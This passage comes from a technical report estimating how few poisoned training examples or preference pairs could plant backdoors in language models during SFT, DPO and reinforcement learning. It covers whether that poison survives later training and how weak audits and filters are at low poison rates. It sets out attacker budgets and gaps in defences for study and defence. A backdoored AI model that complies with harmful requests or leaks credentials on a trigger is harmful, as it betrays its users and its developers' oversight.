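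### Who could supply these pairs

The table applies the smallest successful poison counts to the example pipeline, on the assumption that the same number would be enough among a million pairs. For preference data that is a guess, because the evidence for a near-constant count comes from SFT. Most of the counts are the smallest that worked in a particular set-up, and some studies did not look for a minimum.

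| Attack | Poisoned pairs | Share of safety pairs | Share of all pairs | Who could supply them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt a reward model (Rando and Tramèr) | 212 | 0.4% | 0.02% | an annotator, in four days of safety work |
| Backdoor through PPO, any topic (Rando and Tramèr) | 2,130 | 4.3% | 0.2% | a safety annotator who poisons 71% of their pairs |
| Backdoor through PPO, one topic (Rando and Tramèr) | 1,280 | 2.6% | 0.1% | a safety annotator who poisons 43% of their pairs |
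| Backdoor through DPO, selected pairs (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | 212 | 0.4% | 0.02% | an intruder or publisher who knows the base model |
| Backdoor through DPO, random pairs (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | 1,700 | 3.4% | 0.2% | a safety annotator who poisons 57% of their pairs |
| Angry phrases, small models (Dutta and colleagues) | 425 | 0.9% | 0.04% | an annotator, if the SFT data reuses their pairs |
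| Longer answers (Wang and colleagues) | 16,500 | 33% | 1.7% | a vendor with a large safety contract |
| Mentions in any answer (Baumgärtner and colleagues) | 2,000 | not about safety | 0.2% | a publisher whose data developers also use for SFT |

### Reinforcement learning with checked rewards

The counts in the table do not apply when a program scores the model's attempts, but part of the explanation for PPO's resistance still does. The model still writes its own attempts, and training can't reward an answer the model never produces. The other obstacles largely disappear, because no reward model has to learn the attacker's preference from a few examples, and a program scores the same answer the same way every time.

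Guo and colleagues attacked this kind of training by adding what they describe as a small amount of poisoned data. Tasks containing their trigger reward harmful responses and penalise refusals. Each rewarded response makes further harmful responses more likely, so the behaviour grows during training. The same feedback made the PPO backdoor start slowly and then spread quickly, but this attack doesn't need to corrupt a reward model first.

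How many tasks an attacker needs should depend heavily on how often the model already does what they want. Training compares several attempts at the same task, so a task teaches nothing if every attempt gets the same mark. If the model shows the behaviour with probability h and makes k attempts, the chance that the marks differ is

1 − (1 − h)^k − h^k.

With eight attempts at a task, the chance that at least one shows the behaviour is about 8 percent when h is 0.01 and 57 percent when h is 0.1. An attacker with 100 poisoned tasks could expect about 8 useful ones in the first pass for a rare behaviour, and 57 for a fairly common one. The $1 million contract considered earlier buys roughly 500 to 5,000 tasks, so its supplier could probably strengthen a habit the model already has. Making a well-trained model comply with dangerous requests would be harder, unless poison at an earlier stage had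 made such answers more common.

An attacker can also corrupt the grader, and the size of that attack depends on how many tasks the grader marks. If one altered environment supports 300 tasks, changing that single program poisons 0.3 percent of a set as large as Olmo 3's. Rando and Tramèr's PPO experiment offers a rough comparison. With 4 percent poison, their reward model scored the safe response higher in only 30 percent of triggered pairs, yet one pass over about 1,700 triggered prompts failed to produce a backdoor. Going by that, 300 tasks would be too few for a jailbreak. But an altered program can reward the chosen behaviour every time, which the reward model did not, so fewer tasks might be enough.

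A rubric applied by a language model gives an attacker more influence than a false label but less than a grading program. The attacker writes the criteria, but the model may apply them inconsistently or ignore one that makes no sense. Developers could measure the difference between rubrics and programs by corrupting the graders of 10, 100 and 1,000 tasks in otherwise identical training runs, once with each type of grader.

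## Does a small poison survive later training stages?

A small amount of SFT poison usually doesn't survive if the developer then trains on clean preference data about the same behaviour. It is more likely to survive if later training doesn't cover that behaviour, or if the attacker can also poison a little of the preference data.

Most of the low SFT poison counts given earlier come from models that researchers tested straight after SFT. A developer would go on to preference training and reinforcement learning before release, so these tests can overstate how well an attack works. Testing one stage alone can also understate it. SFT poison may look harmless after clean DPO, and a few hundred poisoned preference pairs may look weak on a clean SFT model, but the two together may produce a reliable backdoor. The clean data can also affect the result. Clarke and colleagues found poison that had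 no effect until they mixed it with similar clean examples.

### Poison at the start or end of SFT

Souly and colleagues tested persistence within a single SFT run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They put all the examples with harmful requests (the poisoned ones and the matching refusals) either before or after the harmless instructions. When the poison came first, training on 100,000 harmless examples reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. The harmless examples contained no refusals of harmful requests, so the backdoor faded without any training that directly opposed it.

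When the poisoned examples came at the end of training, 20 failed to create a backdoor, but 100 or more succeeded. Yet 20 at the start of a run of about 10,000 examples left a backdoor that still worked at the end, so harmless training before the poison must have made the backdoor harder to learn. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but they also found that fewer poisoned examples were enough at the end when less harmless training came before them.

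Attackers can rarely choose when their examples appear during SFT, because developers normally shuffle the data. But the order of the training stages is fixed, so an attacker who poisons only the SFT data needs the backdoor to survive every later stage.

A small amount of training that targets a backdoor's behavior can weaken it more than a large amount of unrelated training. Souly and colleagues trained the German backdoor into two GPT-3.5-turbo models, one with 90 poisoned examples and the other with 180, then fine-tuned both on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples sharply reduced the backdoor's success rate, and at least 100 brought it below 30 percent, though not to zero. A developer could do this without knowing the trigger, but would have to guess what the backdoor does.

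A high success rate straight after poisoning is a poor predictor of how long a backdoor will last. In the Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues distributed the poison through the batches in three different ways, and each gave almost perfect success. When they continued pretraining on clean text, all three backdoors weakened, but at different speeds, and one that weakened faster than another at first was the stronger of the two by the end.

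### Clean training after poisoned SFT

Sanderson and colleagues tested whether a backdoor planted during SFT survived later training in Llama-3 8B and in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. After SFT, they trained each model with DPO or PPO on Anthropic's harmlessness data, then checked its answers to 250 harmful requests. The backdoor worked on more than 90 percent of triggered requests after SFT, but on almost none after clean DPO or PPO. For Qwen3 1.7B, the success rate after clean DPO was 0 percent even when the attacker had poisoned 4 percent of the refusals, or 180 examples.

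The clean data in this test was about as helpful to the defender as it could be, because every preference pair concerned harmlessness, the behaviour under attack. The example pipeline has slightly more safety pairs (50,000 compared with about 42,500), but they are mixed with 950,000 other pairs. The experiment does not show whether this mixing would weaken the cleaning effect.

Clean DPO on a different subject can leave a backdoor or other poison in place. In *Thought-Transfer*, the attacker poisoned the reasoning in the SFT examples, and the researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO for two epochs on 10,000 clean pairs about mathematics. Attack success fell but stayed above 50 percent, and the model's benchmark scores also fell.

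Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks seems to do even less. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied an attacker who supplies a finished model with a backdoor, which is more control than any data supplier has. The backdoor makes a software engineering agent leak a file of credentials. The developer then trains the model on clean data, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning that rewards solving software issues. Success on 100 triggered cases changed as follows:

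| Model | As supplied | After clean SFT | After clean reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Almost all of the reduction came from SFT. Reinforcement learning changed the rates by at most one percentage point, but in a second test, with the trigger near the start of the task, the 30B model's rate rose from 6 to 12 percent. One would expect little reduction from reinforcement learning if the clean tasks never contain the trigger, because keeping the backdoor then doesn't lower the model's reward.

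### Poison that begins in pretraining

Pretraining poison has to survive the most later training, and some kinds do. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the tokens and then applied clean SFT and DPO for both helpfulness and safety. They tried four attacks:

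| Behaviour the attacker wanted | Trigger | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | yes | up to 100% of triggered answers |
| Repeat the prompt, including private parts | yes | models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Prefer one product, or believe a false comparison | no | models favoured the attacker's choice more often than clean models did |
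| Comply with harmful requests | yes | no consistent increase in unsafe answers |

They tested lower rates only for the gibberish backdoor. It clearly persisted at 0.001 percent, and 0.01 percent worked about as well as 0.1 percent. A rate of 0.001 percent is about a million poisoned tokens, a little over twice the 420,000 in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a similar backdoor in pretraining. A gibberish backdoor planted with a few hundred documents could therefore plausibly survive post-training, but Souly and colleagues did not post-train those models.

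The pattern in the table fits the other experiments. Ordinary post-training barely addresses gibberish after a secret string, whereas safety training directly teaches models to refuse harmful requests. But the jailbreak result is weaker evidence than it looks. The poisoned models often produced incoherent text when the prompt contained the trigger, so some effect of the poison had survived. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which were trained on only about 5 percent of the data in a full pretraining run, may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. They also contrast their result with that of Hubinger and colleagues, who found that safety training failed to remove backdoors inserted by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data.

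The newest experiment also measured the poison's effect after reinforcement learning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a command-line agent run the attacker's command. They again poisoned 0.1 percent of 100 billion tokens, and the rest of the training was clean. With a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command for 92.0 percent of prompts after SFT, 91.3 percent after DPO and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. With a rare string as the trigger, it did so for 10.5 percent of prompts after reinforcement learning. Smaller models were less vulnerable to both triggers.

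In these percentages, a prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, 92.7 percent would correspond to about 8 percent of single attempts, and 10.5 percent to about 0.35 percent. If some prompts were more vulnerable than others, the average single-attempt rates would be higher. This measure suits an attacker who can keep trying, but the figures are not comparable to the single-attempt rates in most other studies.

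At a rate of 0.0005 percent, or 2,500 documents, the rare trigger still worked on 1.4 percent of prompts, which is probably less than an attacker would want. That figure comes from one training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison gave only 0.8 percent, so the result shows only that some effect can remain.

### A "fixed total budget" across two stages

For small budgets, the most important result from Sanderson and colleagues is that SFT poison and DPO poison work better together. They compare several ways of dividing what they call a fixed total budget of 1.5 percent. But the SFT percentages are shares of 4,500 refusals and the DPO percentages are shares of the preference pairs, so adding them does not give a meaningful total.

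The table converts the rates to counts for Qwen3 1.7B, assuming that the DPO runs used the full harmlessness set of about 42,500 pairs:

| SFT poison | DPO poison | Sum of the percentages | Total poison count | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (180 examples) | none | 4% | 180 | 0% |
| none | 1.5% (638 pairs) | 1.5% | 638 | 92.8% |
| none | 2% (850 pairs) | 2% | 850 | 100% |
| 0.5% (23 examples) | 1% (425 pairs) | 1.5% | 448 | 100% |
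| 2% (90 examples) | 0.5% (213 pairs) | 2.5% | 303 | 60.8% |

The split attack looks better when judged by the number of poisoned items than it does in the paper. It succeeded on 18 more of the 250 test requests than the DPO-only attack with the same nominal budget, while using 30 percent fewer poisoned items. Another training run might change the small difference in success, but the reduction in poison is substantial.

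Two of the paper's other comparisons are unsound. Sanderson and colleagues say the combination in the last row used a larger total budget and achieved less, but it had about a third fewer poisoned examples and pairs than the split that reached 100 percent. They also treat SFT poison alone as a failed use of the same budget, but 1.5 percent of the refusals is only 68 examples, and they report no SFT-only run with close to 448. Even counts are an imperfect basis for comparison, because a poisoned SFT example contains a harmful answer that the attacker supplied, while a poisoned pair only reverses a label.

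SFT poison contributed nothing when the DPO data was clean, so the paper's description of the two contributions as additive is loose. A few bad SFT examples seem instead to help the later poison take effect sooner, and the split attack did reach high success earlier in DPO training.

DPO poison alone was unusually effective here. Pathmanathan and colleagues, using random pairs from the same dataset, needed 4 or 5 percent for a strong effect on Llama 2 7B. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO runs in which 10 percent of the pairs were poisoned. Two models then preferred the attacker's response in about 99 percent of the poisoned training pairs, but they produced the attacker's intended behaviour much less reliably on new prompts. DPO trains a model on comparisons between two responses, so the model can learn to prefer one without becoming likely to write it.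 If a response starts with a one-in-a-million chance and becomes a hundred times more likely, users will still almost never see it. SFT poison could help by making the response more common before DPO begins.

### Poisoned reward models need help from SFT

With PPO, the two kinds of poison depended on each other even more. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 5 percent of the reward model's pairs, about 2,130, and left SFT clean, the backdoor almost never worked. Adding SFT poison made it work in the larger models. In Llama-3 8B, poisoning 0.5 percent of the refusals (23 examples) was enough to make triggered answers clearly more harmful. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, resisted even with 10 percent reward-model poison. The paper attributes its main grid of PPO results to that model, which must be a mistake, but separate results for Llama show the same dependence on both stages.

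This fits the earlier explanation of PPO's resistance, since SFT poison supplies the harmful answers that a corrupted reward model can then reward.

The result also affects how to read Rando and Tramèr's 5 percent threshold. Their models had already gone through SFT on the preferred responses from the poisoned pairs. They say in a footnote that the attack also works with clean SFT data, but their reported PPO results start from poisoned SFT. If Sanderson and colleagues are right, an annotator whose data reaches only the reward model may need more than 2,130 pairs, or may fail altogether. The disagreement could also come from the starting models, since 4,500 explicit refusals probably left fewer harmful answers for PPO to reinforce.

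Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates an SFT backdoor without eliminating it. Their two-stage runs do not quite test this, because they introduced the poisoned preference data while the backdoor was still active. Their three-stage pipeline is a better test, because it ran clean DPO between poisoned SFT and poisoned PPO. Some trace of the SFT backdoor may have remained after the clean DPO, but an attacker with this budget could not reactivate it by poisoning the reward model. Poison introduced during DPO, however, did persist into PPO.

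### Who could reach both stages?

The paper's strong results use the same trigger in both stages, although it presents the attacks as collaboration between adversaries. When Sanderson and colleagues gave the SFT and DPO attackers different triggers, they found no sign that either attack helped the other. A clean reward model scored Llama's answers at 1.14 on average without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. Using both triggers gave about the same result as the DPO trigger alone. Two attackers who don't know about each other would therefore gain little from each other, and the realistic threat is one attacker with access to both stages, or several who coordinate.

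An ordinary user is unlikely to be able to poison both stages, because users don't write SFT responses. A dataset's publisher may contribute to both stages but control too little of the data in each. For example, WildJailbreak's publisher supplied prompts for both stages of Olmo 3 but none of the responses.

The work is small for an annotator. At 60 pairs a day, 425 pairs take about a week, and 23 written answers take 12 days even at the slow pace of current expert projects. It is harder to get both jobs on the same model, with safety prompts in each and permission to write the prompts. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors both wrote answers and ranked responses, so this was plausible in 2022. It would be much harder for someone like Katya, who didn't know whose model she was training.

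An annotator can poison both SFT and preference training if the developer reuses the same data for both. In the experiments by Rando and Tramèr, the same false label poisoned both stages. Zhang et al. and Hu et al. also used preferred responses from Anthropic's dataset for SFT and then ran DPO on the same source. A mislabeled response is a weaker SFT example than a harmful answer written for the purpose, but it takes the attacker no extra work.

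A vendor that sells both written answers and preference pairs has the easiest access. An intruder there would have to alter about 450 records, or 0.02 percent of the SFT examples and 0.85 percent of the safety pairs in the example pipeline. The records for both stages would also have to go to the same customer, and no one has tested whether those counts would still be enough among a million pairs.

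## Do checks and defences catch poison at low rates?

Any poison that checks remove must be subtracted from the attacker budgets estimated so far. How much they would remove at realistic rates is largely unknown, because researchers have tested almost all published defences on data with at least 1 percent poison. Arithmetic gives a partial answer. An ordinary audit would expose an annotator who falsifies half of their work, but probably not one who falsifies a twentieth. A good automatic filter could stop a small attack more easily than a large one, if it still catches the same proportion of the poison when there is very little of it.

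### Checks on annotators

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) lists the usual checks, including test questions with known answers, measures of how often annotators agree, and monitoring by AI. When work falls short, developers commonly retrain the annotators or discard the poor items, according to *Users as Annotators* (2025).

Test questions work best against carelessness. Suppose 60 of an annotator's 3,000 pairs are test questions. Someone who reverses a random 5 percent of labels will get about three extra questions wrong, which is hard to distinguish from honest mistakes. Someone who reverses labels only when a trigger or a chosen subject comes up will pass every time, unless a test question happens to include that trigger or subject. Both papers also point out that preference data often has no true answer. Developers therefore have to write test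 questions about clear-cut cases, which a saboteur can answer honestly.

Human reviewers have a similar difficulty. Instructions that Cox obtained tell people who review OpenAI contractors to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue" when they suspect AI-written work, but a few dozen false labels among thousands form little pattern.

A language model can check far more items than people can. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on teaching AI agents to respect privacy, a model compared every annotator's written explanation with the response they had chosen. People then investigated annotators with poor explanations and removed some of them. A saboteur would have to invent a plausible reason for each false choice, which is tedious for 2,000 pairs but manageable for 50. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) uses a model to look for contradictory labels in HH-RLHF and instructs it to ignore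 any choice that is a toss-up. That avoids accusing honest annotators but lets through false labels on close calls, the kind that the RankPoison attack used to make answers longer.

Removing duplicates limits an attacker who submits the same thing many times. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), a contributor adds 100 poisoned SFT examples so that the model will reveal other contributors' training questions. The paper's detection scores imply that these examples contained only about five distinct instructions, so a developer who kept one example per instruction would have removed about 95 of them. But that rule is too strict for datasets like the Olmo 3 mix, which repeats mathematics prompts with different solutions.

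### An audit of one annotator

Honest annotators disagree so often that a little sabotage is hard to notice. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, and that a second group, who had produced none of the training data, agreed 77 percent of the time. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time.

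Suppose a developer has a second, honest person label some of an annotator's pairs again. Let d be the rate at which honest people disagree, and f the share of labels that the annotator reverses. A reversal turns an agreement into a disagreement and the other way round, so

measured disagreement = d(1 − f) + (1 − d)f = d + f(1 − 2d).

If d is 30 percent and f is 5 percent, measured disagreement rises to 32 percent. The standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is √(d(1 − d) / n) for n double-labelled pairs. With 300 pairs it is 2.6 percentage points, which is larger than the 2-point rise, so the developer cannot use the audit to tell the saboteur from an honest colleague. With 3,000 pairs it is 0.84 points, and the rise is about 2.4 standard errors.

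But 3,000 pairs is everything this annotator produces in 50 days, so the developer would have to pay for all of the work twice. The example pipeline needs about 333 such annotators, and investigating everyone more than 2.4 standard errors above the average would flag two or three honest people by chance. Honest annotators also differ in how often they disagree with others, which would add false alarms.

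The same formula gives the size of audit that would produce a difference of 2.4 standard errors for some of the attacks described earlier, if one annotator with 3,000 pairs carried them out alone:

| Pairs the annotator falsifies | Earlier attack with this count | Measured disagreement | Double-labelled pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (5%) | none | 32% | 3,000 |
| 212 (7%) | corrupt a reward model | 33% | 1,500 |
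| 1,280 (43%) | backdoor through PPO, one topic | 47% | 42 |
| 2,130 (71%) | backdoor through PPO, any topic | 58% | 15 |

The last two figures are rough because the standard error is only approximate in such small samples. A developer who double-labels 2 percent of each annotator's work, or 60 pairs, would still have a good chance of catching either PPO attack. The same audit would be useless against an annotator who wanted only to corrupt the reward model.

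Developers can get more from an audit by choosing the pairs carefully. If they use clear-cut pairs, on which honest people disagree only 10 percent of the time, an annotator who reverses 5 percent of labels will differ from honest annotators by about 2.3 standard errors over 300 pairs. Sorting pairs by subject could help even more. If an annotator reverses every label on one subject, disagreement on that subject rises from 30 to 70 percent, and about ten double-labelled pairs would be enough to notice. But the developer doesn't know which subject to check, and testing hundreds of them would again produce false alarms.

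Strict screening of annotators can also distort the data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. A developer who dismisses everyone with unusual answers may therefore change what the model learns more than a saboteur would.

### A filter on 100,000 items

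An automatic filter examines every item, so the size of the sample is no longer a problem. Let p be the number of poisoned items among N, c the share of them that the filter catches, and e the share of clean items that it removes by mistake. Then

poisoned items left = p(1 − c)

share of removals that are right = cp / (cp + e(N − p)).

A filter that catches 95 percent of the poison and removes 1 percent of the clean data would do the following in a set of 100,000:

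| | 5% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned items submitted | 5,000 | 100 |
| Poisoned items removed | 4,750 | 95 |
| Clean items removed | 950 | 999 |
| Removals that are right | 83% | 9% |
| Poisoned items left | 250 | 5 |

The filter looks much worse at a poison rate of 0.1 percent, because more than nine in ten of the items it removes are clean. This matters if people have to inspect the removed items or if the developer wants to know whether an attack took place, but it matters little if the developer only deletes them, because the loss of clean data is about 1 percent at both poison rates.

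Whether an attack works depends on how much poison remains after filtering. The German backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size they tried. Five remaining examples are probably too few, while 250 are more than enough, so the same filter would probably stop the small attack but fail against the large one. To get 50 examples past it, an attacker would have to submit 1,000. The contributor of a single task could not submit that many, but the average contributor to a collection like *Super-NaturalInstructions* just about could.

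All this assumes that c stays at 95 percent when poison is rare. If c fell to 50 percent, 50 of the attacker's 100 examples would remain, about as many as the German backdoor needed.

### Filters for SFT data

The filter that Wan and colleagues tested caught about half of the poison. They trained a model for two epochs on their dataset, which included 100 falsely labelled examples, and then removed the examples that the model predicted worst, which tend to include falsely labelled ones. Removing 6.3 percent of the data took out 50 of the 100 poisoned examples. After retraining, the attack succeeded 35.2 percent of the time, down from 92.8 percent, and accuracy on clean validation data fell by 3 percent.

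At a poison rate of 2 percent, roughly one in six of the examples the filter removed was poisoned. If it performed the same way on the example pipeline's 100,000 SFT examples, it would delete 6,300 of them to remove 50 of 100 poisoned ones. Its performance also depends on when the developer measures the loss. Removing half of the poisoned examples would mean deleting 22.4 percent of the data if the loss were measured with an untrained model, and 53.2 percent with a model trained for six epochs, which has already learned the poison. A developer who doesn't know whether there is any poison cannot tell the best time to measure it.

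Wan and colleagues also tried to keep the model from learning the poison. Stopping after two epochs, when the attack was still weak, lowered accuracy by 4.5 percent. Training for the full ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate reduced the attack's success rate to 29.9 percent and lowered accuracy by 8 percent. Neither measure requires finding the poison, so it doesn't matter that rare poison is hard to find, but both lower accuracy just as much when the data is clean.

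More recent detectors have done no better against poison that looks ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* tested three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Of the 5,140 examples, 100 were poisoned, again about 2 percent. Five of the nine detector settings caught none. The best setting, which looked only at the responses, caught 39 percent, while the language model caught 4 percent. About 60 poisoned examples would have survived the best filter, and 50 were enough to make several models reveal much more of their training data. The researchers also gave the detectors an advantage by setting them to flag 2 percent of the examples, the true share of poison, which a real developer would not know.

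A filter's success seems to depend mostly on how conspicuous the poison is. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested a word-frequency filter and a language model judge on a standard backdoor dataset with an odd inserted word, and both removed all of the poison. The paper also tested them on poison that slants a model towards a subject without openly mentioning it. Neither filter caught more than 6 percent of this poison, even when the judge had a full description of the attack. The two filters removed 3.6 and 7.8 percent of clean data, so they did little better than chance.

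This is weaker evidence about small amounts of poison than it might seem, because Draganov and colleagues tested the filters on datasets that were 50 to 100 percent poison. The attack's success also depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. An attacker who can supply only 0.1 percent of the data would probably achieve nothing with this method, whether or not the developer filters the data.

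### Methods that need a visible cluster

Some defences look for a group of similar examples, so they get weaker as poison becomes rarer. Spectral methods, which come from image classification, represent each example as a list of numbers and find the direction in which the examples vary most. If poisoned examples make up a share ε of the data and lie at an average distance Δ from the clean ones in some direction, they add

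ε(1 − ε)Δ²

to the variance in that direction. Lowering ε from 5 to 0.1 percent makes this about 48 times smaller. To stand out equally well, the poisoned examples would have to lie about seven times as far from the clean ones.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tried a spectral method on poisoned preference pairs and found that it did not usefully separate them from clean pairs, even when 5 percent of the pairs were poisoned. They also grouped the pairs by their gradients, meaning the changes each pair would make to the model. The groups that consisted mostly of poison contained only one to five pairs, so deleting them would have made little difference. Their attack worked with 0.5 percent of the pairs poisoned, but they report no test of a defence at that rate. These two methods would be unlikely to do better there, since the poisoned pairs would form even less of a cluster.

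They also removed the 10 percent of pairs with the highest loss, as Wan and colleagues had done for SFT, and missed most of the poison. Removing the pairs with the lowest loss caught about 60 percent of the poison that the attacker had selected for its effect, but did poorly when the attacker had chosen pairs at random. The high-loss filter's failure at 5 percent poison does not guarantee that it would fail at 0.5 percent, because the model would learn rarer poison less thoroughly, and the poisoned pairs might then have a higher loss and be easier to spot.

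Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, designed an SFT filter that scores each example separately, because clustering fails when poison is too sparse to form a group. The filter measures how evenly an example's gradient spreads over different directions. If p₁ to pₖ are the shares of the gradient's k largest singular values, which measure its strength in each direction, the score is

−(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k.

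Poisoned examples tend to score higher, supposedly because they have to teach both the ordinary task and the backdoor. The filter caught every poisoned example at poison rates from 1 to 90 percent, while two clustering methods did much worse at both ends of that range.

The filter's false alarm rate varied widely between datasets. When 10 percent of the examples were poisoned, the published scores imply that the filter discarded 8 to 10 percent of the clean examples in one question-answering dataset and less than 0.05 percent in another. If the example pipeline contained 100 poisoned examples, about 1 percent of the removed examples would be poisoned at the first false alarm rate, and at least two thirds at the second.

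The method also depends partly on clusters. It places the cut-off between two peaks in the distribution of scores, and uses a fixed value if there is no second peak. A hundred poisoned examples in 100,000 would hardly form a peak, so at realistic rates the filter would probably have to use the fixed value. All the poison in these tests also made the model add the same message to its answers, which is easier to detect than varied, plausible responses.

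A language model judge can have the same weakness. When Draganov and colleagues' judge wasn't told about the attack, it first looked for suspicious themes in 1,000 examples and then searched the whole dataset for them. At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, those 1,000 examples would include about one that was poisoned, which gives the judge little basis for identifying a theme.

### Defences for preference data

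In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) look for harmful labels instead of unusual ones by estimating how much each training pair increases a reward model's error on a small set of trusted pairs. In a set of 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, they reversed 6.56 percent of the labels to favour long answers, or 4.17 percent to favour flattering ones. Their method detected the reversed labels more accurately than GPT-4o or standard outlier detection did.

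The method needs trusted pairs that show the fault, but not a cluster. Min and colleagues built one set of 2,629 pairs for length and another of 171 for flattery. A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger could not build such a set, and ordinary trusted pairs would probably not reveal the damage. The method also flags many pairs that nobody poisoned. When people examined 100 pairs that it had flagged in the original data, they judged 47 to be mislabelled. Correcting those labels would be useful, but a few malicious ones would be hard to distinguish from so many honest mistakes.

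Another approach is to limit the damage without identifying the false labels. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) remove the pairs whose reversal would change DPO training the most, whether or not anyone has reversed them. Some versions also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. Yang, Xu and Lai prove a limit on the damage from any attack that reverses no more than a chosen number of labels. The proof covers only very simple models, and the main experiments trained 384 parameters on top of fixed text features.

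With 30 percent of labels reversed, which they call a stress test, the defence helped considerably against some attacks. They also tried smaller attacks on 6,000 pairs from each of three public datasets, and measured how far the resulting model was from one trained on clean data (lower is better):

| Dataset | 5% reversed, no defence | 5% reversed, removal and penalty | 30% reversed, no defence | 30% reversed, removal and penalty |
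|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.110 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.120 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.030 |

At 5 percent poison, the defence moved the model further from the clean one than the attack alone did. The penalty distorts training by a similar amount at any poison rate, so the trade-off would presumably be even worse at 0.1 percent. It might be different for a backdoor, because an average over ordinary prompts barely measures the harm a backdoor does.

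Defences against random errors can help an attacker. Yang and colleagues tested an earlier method that corrects for labels reversed at random. When 30 percent of labels were reversed at random, the method reduced the distance to the clean model from 0.041 to 0.010, but it increased that distance from 0.289 to 1.079 when an attacker chose the labels.

The lowest poison rates in these tests were:

| Defence | Lowest rate tested | Result at that rate | Needs a cluster of poison? |
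|---|---|---|---|
| Removing high-loss examples (Wan and colleagues) | 2% | half caught | no |
| Stopping early (Wan and colleagues) | 2% | attack success fell from 92.8% to 21.4% | no |
| Spectral and gradient grouping (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | 5% | little or nothing caught | yes |
| Unusual-text detectors (*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*) | 2% | 39% caught at best | no, but the poison must look unusual |
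| Gradient scores (Zhao and colleagues) | 1% | all caught | only to set the cut-off |
| Influence on trusted pairs (Min and colleagues) | 4.17% | better than GPT-4o and outlier detection | no, but needs trusted examples of the fault |
| Removing high-impact pairs, with a penalty (Yang and colleagues) | 5% | worse than no defence | no |

The only result below 1 percent is second-hand. *SAFER* (2025), a study of what reward models learn about safety, cites Wu and colleagues (2024), in which attackers manipulated models by reversing 0.3 percent of the preference labels and got past conventional defences. In the example pipeline, 0.3 percent is 3,000 pairs, or one annotator's full output. But the attackers used gradients or distances between examples to choose which labels to reverse, which requires access to the whole dataset.
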